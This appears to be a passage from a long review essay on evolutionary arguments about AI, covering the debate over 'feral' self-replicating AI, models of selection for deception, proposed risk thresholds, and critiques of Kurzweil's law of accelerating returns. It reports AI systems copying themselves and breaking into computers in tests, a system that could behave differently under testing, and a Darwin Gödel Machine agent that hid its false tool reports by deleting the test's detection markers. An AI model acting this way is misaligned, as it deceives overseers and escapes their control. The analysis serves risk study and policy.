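Organisms have to wait for useful mutations, and what they learn during their lives doesn't change the genes they pass on. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that publicised the PNAS paper, explains that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design. A language model could also predict which abilities it needs to survive and copy itself, then find existing code that provides them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

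In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the economists Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled how much difference inherited learning and design could make. In each generation of their model, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds. Those who choose the other leave no offspring. A family line grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action matches how often that action succeeds. If an action succeeds with probability p and a share f of the line chooses it, the growth lost per generation is p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)), which is zero when f equals p.

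Lo and Zhao started with a population suited to a world in which one action succeeded 40% of the time, then raised that action's success rate to 60%. The formula gives a loss of 0.081, or about 8% of growth per generation. One individual in 10,000 already had the right behaviour for the new world. With natural selection alone, the population took about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the loss, because the well-adapted individuals were rare and gained slowly on the rest.

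When the others could also learn, closing 10% of the gap in each generation and passing on the improvement, it took 22 generations. When they could also design one new variant of themselves per generation, it took about six, and with ten variants about four. The exact figures depend on the settings Lo and Zhao chose, but in general a population that can learn adapts faster because it doesn't have to wait for a rare type to take over.

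Boudry and Friederich think evolution becomes less Darwinian as more of it is planned, and they ask why highly intelligent AI systems would leave their own development to blind selection. But planning doesn't end competition. If a thousand AI systems each carefully designed their successors, the designs that spread most would still become the most common.

### Harm without superior intelligence

Müller and colleagues think the ability to evolve may be a more important threshold than AGI. They say evolvable AI "might pose risks long before it would evolve to that point", as quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a version of Boudry's essay from May 2026.

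A parasite can control its host without being cleverer than the host. One of Hendrycks's examples is the lancet liver fluke, a worm that infects ants and makes them climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats them. This gets the fluke into the animal's liver, where it lives as an adult. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of evolving robots, argues that robots with only an animal's intelligence could do serious harm because of their bodies, especially if large numbers worked together as ants and wasps do.

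Flukes, however, evolved their powers over a very long history with their hosts, which a digital parasite would lack at first. The argument that AI could be dangerous even at low intelligence therefore depends on AI evolving quickly enough to make up for this.

### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection halfway through his argument. He uses the broad sense to show that AI will evolve, then predicts selfishness from what blind selection does in the wild. Dog breeding also meets the three conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding.

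Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape this control go feral, and blind selection resumes. Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AI is domesticated in this sense because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

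They add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could select AI for its deadliness, just as some people have bred dogs to fight. The danger would then come from the breeders' aims, and people could deal with it as they deal with other dangerous weapons or products.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition need not produce selfish AI. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. In 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, exposing serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich make a similar case for nuclear power, but they accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and engineers understand so little of what happens inside it. Airline passengers also have a strong reason to care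 about safety because they are on board when a plane crashes, whereas a company that uses a ruthless AI agent may profit while other people are harmed.

### Who controls reproduction?

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals and pets is falsely reassuring. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk or the size of corn cobs, which don't affect who is in control. AI developers select for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it could not escape even if it somehow acquired a drive to do so. Agents that write software and use the internet are a much better test of whether more capable AI is harder to control.

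The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can download, copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Even if the developer selects docile models, websites may select ones that hold users' attention, and criminals may select ones that get past filters.

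Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who bred them for different traits. Such variety should make it less likely that every AI system ends up selfish in the same way. This argument holds for traits on which breeders differ, but nearly all breeders share some pressures. Whatever people use AI for, they will tend to keep versions that seem useful and are hard to replace, two of the traits that worry Hendrycks.

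### Is it safe to breed by outward behaviour?

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary that PNAS published in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but said the trio had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that with so much at stake, people should act before they are certain, and that even breeding under human control can go wrong.

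Those who see evolving AI as a threat argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare disasters. Suppose a system fails catastrophically in one situation in a million. Ten thousand random tests would have a 99% chance of missing the fault, but a service handling a billion requests a day would run into it about a thousand times daily.

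In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants this risk but doesn't think it is new, since dog breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich had already conceded that such breeding can go wrong, as when a dormant gene became active again in potatoes and made them poisonous. But a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a potato, could recognise a test and behave differently until it is over.

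Boudry and Friederich also considered the possibility that an AI system might hide selfish aims. They object that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows how the threat could build up without any selfish aims at the start. In his model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. That share is the system's fitness. Fitness doesn't have to rise, since a system might design worse successors, which design worse ones still. But Harris proves that it approaches the highest level the population can reach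 if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself.

If people give more computing power to AI systems that impress them, and a system can seem more impressive by misleading people, selection will favour deception as well as ability. Suppose two lines of AI start out equal in size and ability, but one exaggerates its results and so grows 10% more per generation. After 25 generations, it will be more than ten times as large as the honest line.

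Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human impressions. This helps only if the test measures the right thing. Lo and Zhao describe an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that was supposed to stop making false reports about the tools it had used. It got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect them, even though the people in charge of the system controlled all reproduction. In Lo and Zhao's own model, agents that aim at a mistaken target reach the wrong behaviour faster when they search more variants, even as their measured performance keeps improving.

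### Do trained systems have interests?

Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI leverage over people, whether the deception comes from evolution or from training. An AI system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including copying itself with variations, and so bring about an ecosystem scenario.

Boudry thinks this misuses the word "deception". A moth whose wings mimic something else passes on more of its genes by fooling predators, even though it doesn't intend to fool them. He says a deployed language model doesn't benefit in this way, since its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. It produces deceptive text because it learned from text people wrote, just as it will declare its love in a romantic story. He also distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are lasting drives tied to self-preservation, from the narrow targets people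 give machines.

The claim that deception has no effect on a model's spread is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, in which he wrote that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. Detected deception therefore does affect which models survive. Undetected deception escapes this penalty, just as the evaders in the table escape removal, and Harris's model shows what can follow if undetected deception is also rewarded. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much deception the companies miss, which is difficult to measure.

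Whether an AI has interests matters less to the danger than Boudry's title suggests. Boudry himself writes that a virus may not want to kill you but can still do plenty of damage. If an AI system copied itself and the copies varied, selection could act on them even if they didn't want anything.

### How near is uncontrolled copying?

In tests, AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, some by breaking into other computers. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but they say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Copying alone isn't enough for that, because selection can't act on identical copies. The copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences, and keep finding computers to run on while people tried to remove them.

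In their PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had spent hundreds of millions of years adapting in wild animals, while AI has always been domesticated. They replied that their point was that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases could jump from animals to humans, and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes and expects feral AI to be just as hard to predict, which is a reason to question whether regulation would work but gives little reason to feel safer.

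He does expect AI to go feral, through an accident or a malicious release, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he predicts an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have competed for decades without a lasting winner, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and domesticated AI could help hunt down feral AI.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. Most computer viruses don't evolve by themselves, as Boudry and Friederich noted, so defenders have mostly faced human programmers. Parasites usually don't wipe out their host species, because they would die out with it. Feral AI would be in the same position only as long as machines couldn't run power stations and make computer chips without people. Boudry acknowledges one exception, that prehistoric humans drove several large animals to extinction. He replies that those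 animals were no match for humans, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI. That argument holds only if domesticated AI is at least as capable as feral AI and stays loyal.

### Safeguards and thresholds

As safeguards, Müller and colleagues propose that people control when AI systems can copy themselves, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change the selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete.

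The argument for absolute control is that any AIs that escape weaker control can multiply, but nobody can now exercise absolute control over models that anyone can download. A more realistic aim is to keep escapes rare and catch them while there are few copies.

Regulators would also need to know which systems to control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published on 10 July, propose an assessment of five properties:

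- whether a system can copy itself or start new instances without human help
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can produce variants, for instance by rewriting or retraining itself
- whether anything selects among those variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding removal
- whether it has access to the outside world, through a web browser, rented computers or robots.

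Rana and Singh want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is. The assessment covers the whole system around a model, because a model that never changes can still be part of an agent that rewrites its own instructions and memory as it works. They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent and give each variant a revocable digital signature. They would also forbid agents from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision. These rules would do little to stop someone who downloads a model and ignores the rules.

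Although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, most of their proposals are prohibitions and requirements without numbers. Epidemiologists use a measure that could help, the average number of new infections each infection causes. An outbreak shrinks when that number stays below one. In the example above, removing 90% of the ordinary copies in each round reduces their numbers only if the survivors multiply less than tenfold before the next round. The evaders increase at any rate of copying, so an average below one across all the copies could hide growth in the copies that matter most.

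## The case against calling technology the next step in evolution

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether an AI system can become a lineage. Critics of the evolutionary argument say that technology as a whole has never become one. Scaruffi (2018) argues this most bluntly in *The Accelerating Evolution of Machines*, saying that people evolved computers, which did not evolve on their own, and that the process would stop if humans died out tomorrow.

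Dependence on people doesn't rule out evolution, though. Maize evolves, even though it holds its seeds so tightly on the cob that it would soon die out without farmers to plant them. A better test is whether machines meet Lewontin's three conditions.

### A hammer, a chip and a language model

| | What varies | What passes on | What reproduces | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Weight, shape, material | The maker's knowledge | Nothing; a smith makes each one | Makers and buyers |
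| Computer chip | Layout and manufacturing process | Design files and factory know-how | Nothing; a factory makes each one | Engineers, then customers |
| Language model | Weights, training data, instructions | Copied weights, or text from an older model | The files, when people or programs copy them | Developers and users |

A hammer leaves no offspring, so if its handle cracks, the smith's next hammer won't inherit the crack. The smith's knowledge does carry over, so people who think hammers evolve usually treat the designs or ideas as the population that evolves. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this approach by calling Darwinian evolution "substrate neutral", meaning that the material doesn't matter.

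People don't copy ideas the way cells copy DNA. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) point out that a student taking notes will correct a lecturer's misspelt word, and that an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his own taste from the start. A cell preserves a mutation whether or not it makes sense. Claidière and colleagues conclude that culture is a population that changes over time, but that selection explains the change only under certain circumstances.

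Foresight plays an even larger part in chip design. Engineers test a new layout in software and correct its faults before a factory makes any copies, whereas a bacterium cannot test a mutation before having it.

### Improvement without selection

An equation published by George Price in 1970 shows how much difference this makes. Let z be a trait, such as the weight of a hammer, and w the number of descendants or pupils that each individual has. The average of z then changes in one generation by

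Δz̄ = cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term, selection, is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more descendants. The second is the average difference between descendants and the individuals they came from. In genetics it is usually close to zero, because mutations are undirected. Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that it is often large in culture, because people change what they learn in consistent directions.

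Suppose half the smiths in a region make hammers weighing 1 kilogram and half make hammers weighing 1.2 kilograms, for an average of 1.1. The makers of heavy hammers train three apprentices each and the others train one each. If the apprentices copied exactly, the average would rise to 1.15. But if every apprentice makes a hammer 0.1 kilograms lighter than the master's, because a lighter hammer is less tiring to swing, the average falls to 1.05. Hammers have become easier to use even though selection favoured heavy ones.

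Nettle simulated song learning with 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Songs became steadily easier to learn in three cases: when learners preferred teachers with simple songs, when they chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard, and when they preferred teachers with complex songs but simplified even more. The three histories looked almost identical, so a record of steady improvement isn't evidence of natural selection.

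*The Fate of Evolutionary Archaeology* (2013) goes further, claiming that the mathematics of natural selection applies only where the inheritance of acquired traits is absent or negligible. Price's equation does apply to culture, but only because it is true of any population. It divides a past change into two parts, one due to selection and one due to transmission, and does not predict future change. Forecasting what machines will become, as Hendrycks does when he expects selfish AI, requires knowing how large each part will be.

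### How far language models fit

Language models come closest to meeting the three conditions, because anyone who has the files can copy them exactly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) provides the best evidence that biological laws apply to them. It shows that when developers train each new model on the output of the last, in the simplest case, rare abilities disappear just as rare gene variants disappear from a small population. If each model learns from n examples, the variety in the population shrinks by a fraction 1/n per generation. With 200 examples, half of it is gone after about 138 generations.

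Adding real data to a training set preserves variety, as immigration does in a population. As long as real examples are a minority, the effect depends on how many there are and hardly at all on their share of the training set. One real example per generation preserves about two-thirds of the original variety, and ten preserve about 95%. Geneticists already had a formula of this form for migrants between islands.

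An equation from population genetics gives a correct and surprising answer about AI, but this part of the theory describes genetic drift, which is change by chance. Gilestro notes that the same process makes rare surnames vanish from small villages. Some trained networks also lost variety more slowly than the equation predicts, while an image generator lost it faster. Gilestro's framework also includes an operator, such as a company, that decides what the models learn from and which ones to combine.

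The family trees of real models show the influence of such operators. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share and adapt each other's work. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as one would expect from inheritance. But two models adapted from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child.

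If mutations were blind, a child would be more like its parent than like its siblings. For example, if each child changed 10 of its parent's 100 traits at random, it would share 90 traits with the parent and only about 81 with a sibling. Siblings can be more like each other than like their parent only if their makers tend to make the same changes. Laufer and colleagues found several such tendencies, including a drift from many languages towards English alone. The study took the traits from the models' descriptions, not their weights, so it is better evidence of what developers want than of how the models work inside.

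Researchers also disagree about what counts as reproduction. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as the units that evolve, and each model's training as its development, like the growth of an embryo. Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls retraining "persistence without descent" rather than reproduction. Each description fits some cases. A model that thousands of developers download and adapt has something like offspring, while a chatbot that a company updates for all its users overnight has changed without any variant outcompeting another.

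### Borrowed parts

Biologists can usually draw the history of animals as a tree, because most animals get their genes only from their parents. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, who collects cornets (small relatives of the trumpet), tried to draw one for his instruments. *Cornets* (2013) describes how his first tree, of 36 cornets, looked like a bush because new features appeared in many lines at once. In 2007 he and Ilya Tëmkin instead published a network of 39 cornets, in which lines join as well as branch.

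The history of the cornet explains why. Around 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the cornet's bell from the right of the valves to the left, which gave players a better grip. Other makers copied the idea, and some added it to cheaper models with an older type of valve, so an old design acquired a feature that had first appeared in a newer one. The deep bend in the tubing of Victorian cornets almost disappeared around 1900 and is now back in fashion.

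Gray, Greenhill and Ross reply that biological evolution is often far from tree-like too. Bacteria take up genes from unrelated species. Borrowing therefore doesn't rule out technological evolution, but it makes ancestry a poor guide to what a machine will be like, since the machine's most important feature may come from a rival's product.

In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, the economist W. Brian Arthur raises a more basic objection about how new technologies arise. No series of small improvements to a piston engine produces a jet engine. Arthur argues that inventors build new technologies by combining existing ones, sometimes to exploit a newly discovered phenomenon. Satellite navigation, for example, combines satellites, radio receivers, computer chips and atomic clocks. In his account, Darwinian selection begins only once a technology exists and people start to refine it. He still calls the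 whole process evolution, because every technology descends from earlier ones.

*An Experiment in Evolution* describes a computer simulation in which Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak tested the idea. They started with one very simple logic circuit and a list of useful tasks. At each step the computer wired existing circuits together at random. If the result could do a task on the list, it became a building block for later combinations. After about 250,000 steps, several runs had produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. By Arthur's count, there are more than 10^177,554 possible circuits with the same number of inputs and outputs, and only one adds correctly. When he and Polak removed the simpler tasks from the list, the complicated circuits never appeared.

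This result partly supports the view Arthur rejects. Lewontin's conditions place no limit on how new variants arise, so they can arise by combination as well as by mutation. The simulation also shows that random variation can produce something nobody designed when somebody keeps whatever works. But Arthur and Polak wrote the list of tasks, and organisms have no such list.

### Tools that improve without understanding

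The argument from foresight depends on toolmakers understanding how their tools work. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Students could slide a weight along each of its four spokes to make it faster. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. The average speed rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour, against a maximum of about 154, but the last students did no better than the first on a test of how the wheel worked.

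A French team repeated the experiment because they suspected a flaw in that test. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, one of the three answers to every question was "no difference", which was always wrong. Students may have chosen it because they expected each answer to be right about equally often. When the team removed that option and added more questions, understanding rose along with speed. Olivier Morin, a critic quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, points out that even in the original study the students avoided settings that were bad in every way, so they weren't tinkering at random.

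Both experiments allow for tools that improve beyond what any one maker could explain. That probably happened often with bows and canoes, which people could adjust, try out and copy. It describes a modern chip much less well, since a chip has billions of parts and depends on theories that engineers learned explicitly. Language models are a partial return to the older pattern, because their developers retain training methods that work without fully knowing why they work.

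### What survives of the two readings

The weak reading of premise 1, that technology came out of biological evolution, is easy to defend, but it doesn't show that technology is the next step in evolution. Evolved beings also created the income tax, which has become more elaborate over time, and nobody calls it the next step in evolution.

Technology follows only the most general laws of biological evolution, such as Price's equation and the arithmetic of drift. Biologists' more specific expectations assume that variation is blind, that change happens in small steps and that inheritance comes mainly from parents. Technology often meets none of these conditions.

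This could change. *Reply to Commentaries on 'An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change'* (2013) considers whether culture might one day cross a "Darwinian threshold", as early life may have done billions of years ago when it moved from freely exchanging parts to true natural selection. AI systems that copied themselves without human help, and passed on their differences, would be obvious candidates for crossing it. The danger view requires only that some future systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so it can hold even if the strong reading of technology's past is wrong. That error would weaken the merger and successor views more, because their supporters appeal to one continuous process running from the first cells to the latest computers.

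### Is there a next step to take?

Even if technology did evolve by natural selection, that would not mean evolution has steps, with one kind of being above another. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, called natural selection "a principle of local adaptation, not of general advance or progress". He accepted that the most complex organisms today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago, but he thought this could happen without anything pushing life toward complexity.

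Gould argued that life had to begin close to the lowest possible complexity, which he called the left wall. A lineage that started there could become more complex but not much simpler. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the wall and each changes by repeated coin flips. Heads makes a lineage one unit more complex, and tails makes it one unit simpler, or leaves it unchanged if it is already at the wall.

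Random moves mostly cancel out, so after 10,000 steps the typical distance from the wall is about the square root of 10,000, or 100 units. Half of the lineages are within 67 units of the wall, and the farthest is about 330 units away. The minimum is still the most likely single value, but on average only about eight lineages are there, and almost as many are at each of the next few values.

The most complex lineage is as likely to become simpler at its next step as to become more complex, although the record's rise from zero to 330, viewed alone, might well suggest a drive towards complexity. The record also rises more and more slowly, because doubling it takes four times as many steps.

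Older textbooks made this mistake when they divided the history of life into ages of invertebrates, fishes, reptiles, mammals and man. Gould objected that these groups do not form a single line of descent, and that bacteria were the most common and successful form of life throughout. Kurzweil's six epochs similarly move from molecules to brains to computers and leave out everything that stayed simple.

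The coin-tossing model only partly matches Gould's picture of life. More than half of its lineages end up well away from the wall, whereas most living things are still about as simple as bacteria. The most likely explanation is that simple organisms do very well as they are. Gould also pointed out that many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors and thrive.

*The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* objects that Gould treats complexity as a product of chance rather than natural selection. But his model is compatible with natural selection. Every change in it, including the evolution of eyes, could be an adaptation to local conditions, and the overall trend would still have no direction as long as those conditions favored simplicity about as often as complexity.

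### Evidence for a direction

Arms races, such as the one between crabs' claws and snails' shells, are one reason to expect evolution to have a direction. The biologist Richard Dawkins considers them real progress because each side's weapons and defences improve over many generations. Gould accepted that they happen but thought they were local. They can also reverse once the enemy disappears, as when birds on islands without predators lost the ability to fly. And Hendrycks points out that arms races often leave neither side better off.

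Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, argues that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable because of convergence, the tendency of separate lineages to arrive at the same solution. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. Gould disagreed, arguing that without the asteroid that struck 65 million years ago, dinosaurs would still dominate and mammals would be insignificant.

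Convergence is good evidence that evolution depends less on chance than Gould believed, at least for eyes. The evidence is weaker for human-level intelligence, which has appeared only once on Earth as far as anyone knows. Lineages also converge on simplicity. Many separate groups of cave animals have lost their sight, and many kinds of parasites have lost organs they no longer need.

Major transitions are the closest thing in biology to real steps. A mitochondrion can no longer live outside its cell, so the descendants of that merger can't easily go back to living separately. In the coin-tossing model, a major transition would be like a new wall at 100 behind any lineage that reached it. Its descendants would then drift upwards from 100 without any drive. But few lineages go through such a transition, and some of those reverse it. The dog cancer that Rainey discusses descends from a mammal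 and now lives as a parasite made of loose cells. If people and AI ever became one evolutionary individual, "next step" would be a fair description, though only of a change in organisation.

Biologists have also devised tests to tell a driven trend from an undirected one. The biologist Daniel McShea developed one that compares ancestors with their descendants in groups that started far from the wall, where complexity can either rise or fall. If nothing drives the trend, increases and decreases should be about equally common. Another test checks whether a group from the complex end of the range also has a long tail towards greater complexity. A driven trend should produce a tail even there, where the wall is too far away to cause one.

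Tests for a tendency towards complexity have given mixed results. Gould reported in 1994 that the first two studies, of mammal backbones and of the shells of extinct sea creatures called ammonites, found no such tendency. In *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019) measured how much the bones along each spine differ in 35 living mammals and 15 fossils of their extinct relatives, and compared seven explanations of how those differences evolved. Random wandering and a steady upward trend fitted worst. The best fit was a pair of jumps, the larger one before true mammals existed. Jones and colleagues suggest that a more active way of life caused the larger jump.

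Other studies have found more lasting trends. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* describes changes within mammals as "both directional and sustained", and *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* reports a driven increase even in a group of bacteria. So Gould was wrong if he meant that nothing ever drives complexity to increase. But these trends are limited to certain features of certain groups. Even within one lineage, complexity can rise on one measure and fall on another. The number of bones in the skull fell along the line that led to mammals, while the backbone became more complex.

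A test of this kind on computer chips would probably find a strong upward trend, since engineers rarely set out to make a slower successor. (Manufacturers still sell huge numbers of very simple chips for toys and kitchen appliances.) In Price's equation, much of that trend would belong to the second term, the changes people make on purpose. Supporters of the merger and successor views can reasonably expect machines to keep improving because engineers want better machines and can plan them, but this reason doesn't depend on the history of life having a direction.

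## Whether technological progress really accelerates

Premise 2 of the evolutionary argument, that processes like evolution accelerate, needs its own evidence, because machines could keep improving for centuries without improving any faster. Progress can accelerate in two ways. In the first, exponential growth, a quantity might double every ten years, so it gains more each decade while its growth rate stays the same. In the second, the growth rate itself rises, so the doublings come closer together. According to Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, technology grows exponentially and the rate of that growth also rises.

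### The law and its derivation

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns rests on the idea that each stage of progress supplies tools for the next. He adds that success attracts money, which speeds up progress further. He worked out the mathematics for computers.

Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, and therefore

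W = W₀ exp(abt)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. This is ordinary exponential growth.

Kurzweil's data showed something faster. The computing power that a dollar bought had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and every year by 2000. He explained this by spending on computers, N, which was also growing exponentially: N = N₀ exp(gt). If knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing power in use, then dW/dt = bNV, and

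W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/g)(exp(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The 2001 essay gives a different solution, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t). Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this is a constant raised to the power t², not a double exponential. Its growth rate rises by equal steps, such as 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, while the growth rate of a double exponential rises by equal factors, such as 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Kurzweil corrected the derivation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book. The error didn't affect his forecasts, because the curve he had fitted to the data in 2001 was a double exponential.

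Kurzweil's equation dW/dt = bV assumes that ten times as much computing power brings ten times as many discoveries a year, regardless of how many discoveries people have already made. The model has no term for discoveries getting harder, though Kurzweil calls it conservative because innovations often multiply each other's effects. He also assumes the growth in spending on computers rather than deriving it from the model. The extra acceleration therefore lasts only as long as that spending keeps growing exponentially, which it can't do for long once computers take up a large part of the economy.

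### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known estimate is that the twenty-first century will produce about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. If the whole of each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. But the rate would rise gradually within each decade, which gives a total of (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years.

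The doubling time affects the result much more than this error does. If the rate doubled every twenty years instead of every ten, the century would bring only about 900 years of progress.

Kurzweil also expected a hundred years' worth of progress in the first 25 years of the century. Nobody can say whether that happened, because there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress. He based the doubling on how quickly new technologies spread. Wide adoption took about a century for the printing press and a few years for the web. But the speed at which inventions spread is weak evidence of how much change each one brings.

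### How the curve and the forecasts have done

Computing power is easier to check. Kurzweil's fitted curve for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2026 this gives about 10¹⁷. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ ordinary calculations per second, or 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000. With very low-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for many neural networks, its advertised maximum is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ per $1,000. This higher figure is the fairer comparison, because Kurzweil assumed cheap neural-network calculations from 2000 onwards, but it is still about 65 times too low to match his figure for 2026.

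Kurzweil correctly wrote that even large errors would shift his dates by only a few years. His curve reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ in 2020, so the card was between four and five years late. But the delay is probably growing. On his curve, the doubling time falls to about ten and a half months by 2026, while his 2024 book gives sixteen months, up from the year he gave in 2001. If sixteen months describes the recent pace, computing power per dollar is still growing exponentially, but the growth has stopped accelerating.

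His other dated forecasts have had mixed results. The astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker reports three of the forecasts below in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), and the rest come from the 2001 essay.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best human at chess | 2000 | Right: Deep Blue won in 1997 |
| Drones are common in war | 2009 | Right |
| A supercomputer does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain | 2010 | About two years late |
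| Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, ends | 2019 | Partly right: cost per transistor stopped falling, but the number on the largest chips kept rising |
| Computers read and understand documents by themselves | 2020 | Nearly right: language models did it unreliably in 2020 and well a few years later |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain | 2023 | Late: it bought less than a tenth of that in 2025 |
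| Medicine can return Kurzweil, born in 1948, to a biological age of 40 | 2024 | Wrong |

In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own accuracy at 86%, though Becker notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Seven forecasts are too few to show which figure is right, but the ones about computers came true on time or a few years late, while the one about the body failed. His forecast that scientists would by now understand every region of the brain also failed. His prediction of human-level AI by 2029 is still open, and it looks far more plausible now than it did in 1999.

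### Milestones chosen by hand

For the period before computers, Kurzweil's evidence is a list of milestones in the history of life and technology. The gaps between them keep shrinking. The horse-drawn cart came about five thousand years before the car, which came less than a century before the Moon landing.

Becker points out that the biological milestones, like Kurzweil's six epochs, mostly lead towards human beings. The technological list leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease and the periodic table, which don't fit the trend. Becker thinks the trend comes from how people remember history. Most people can name hundreds of people from the twentieth century and hardly anyone from the twelfth, though plenty happened then too.

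Accused of hand-picking his milestones, Kurzweil replied that he had found the same trend in lists from fifteen different sources. But their compilers were all looking back from about the same date. Someone drawing up a list in 1500 would probably have found milestones getting closer together towards 1500.

The shape of the trend also suggests a problem of perspective. On Kurzweil's chart, the gap after each milestone is roughly proportional to how long ago the milestone happened. If one came 1,000 years ago, the next might come 500 years ago, then 250, then 125, with infinitely many before today. Taken literally, this would mean that progress became infinite at about the time he drew the chart. Exponential growth doesn't converge on a particular date in this way.

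### Do new paradigms always arrive?

A second objection is that exponential growth always ends. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run out of food, then their numbers level off. Becker applies this to Moore's law. Silicon atoms are about 0.2 nanometres across and the smallest experimental transistors about 0.3, so transistors can hardly shrink further. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer on Intel's board, told him that chipmakers now fit more transistors on a chip by stacking them, which can't continue exponentially for long either.

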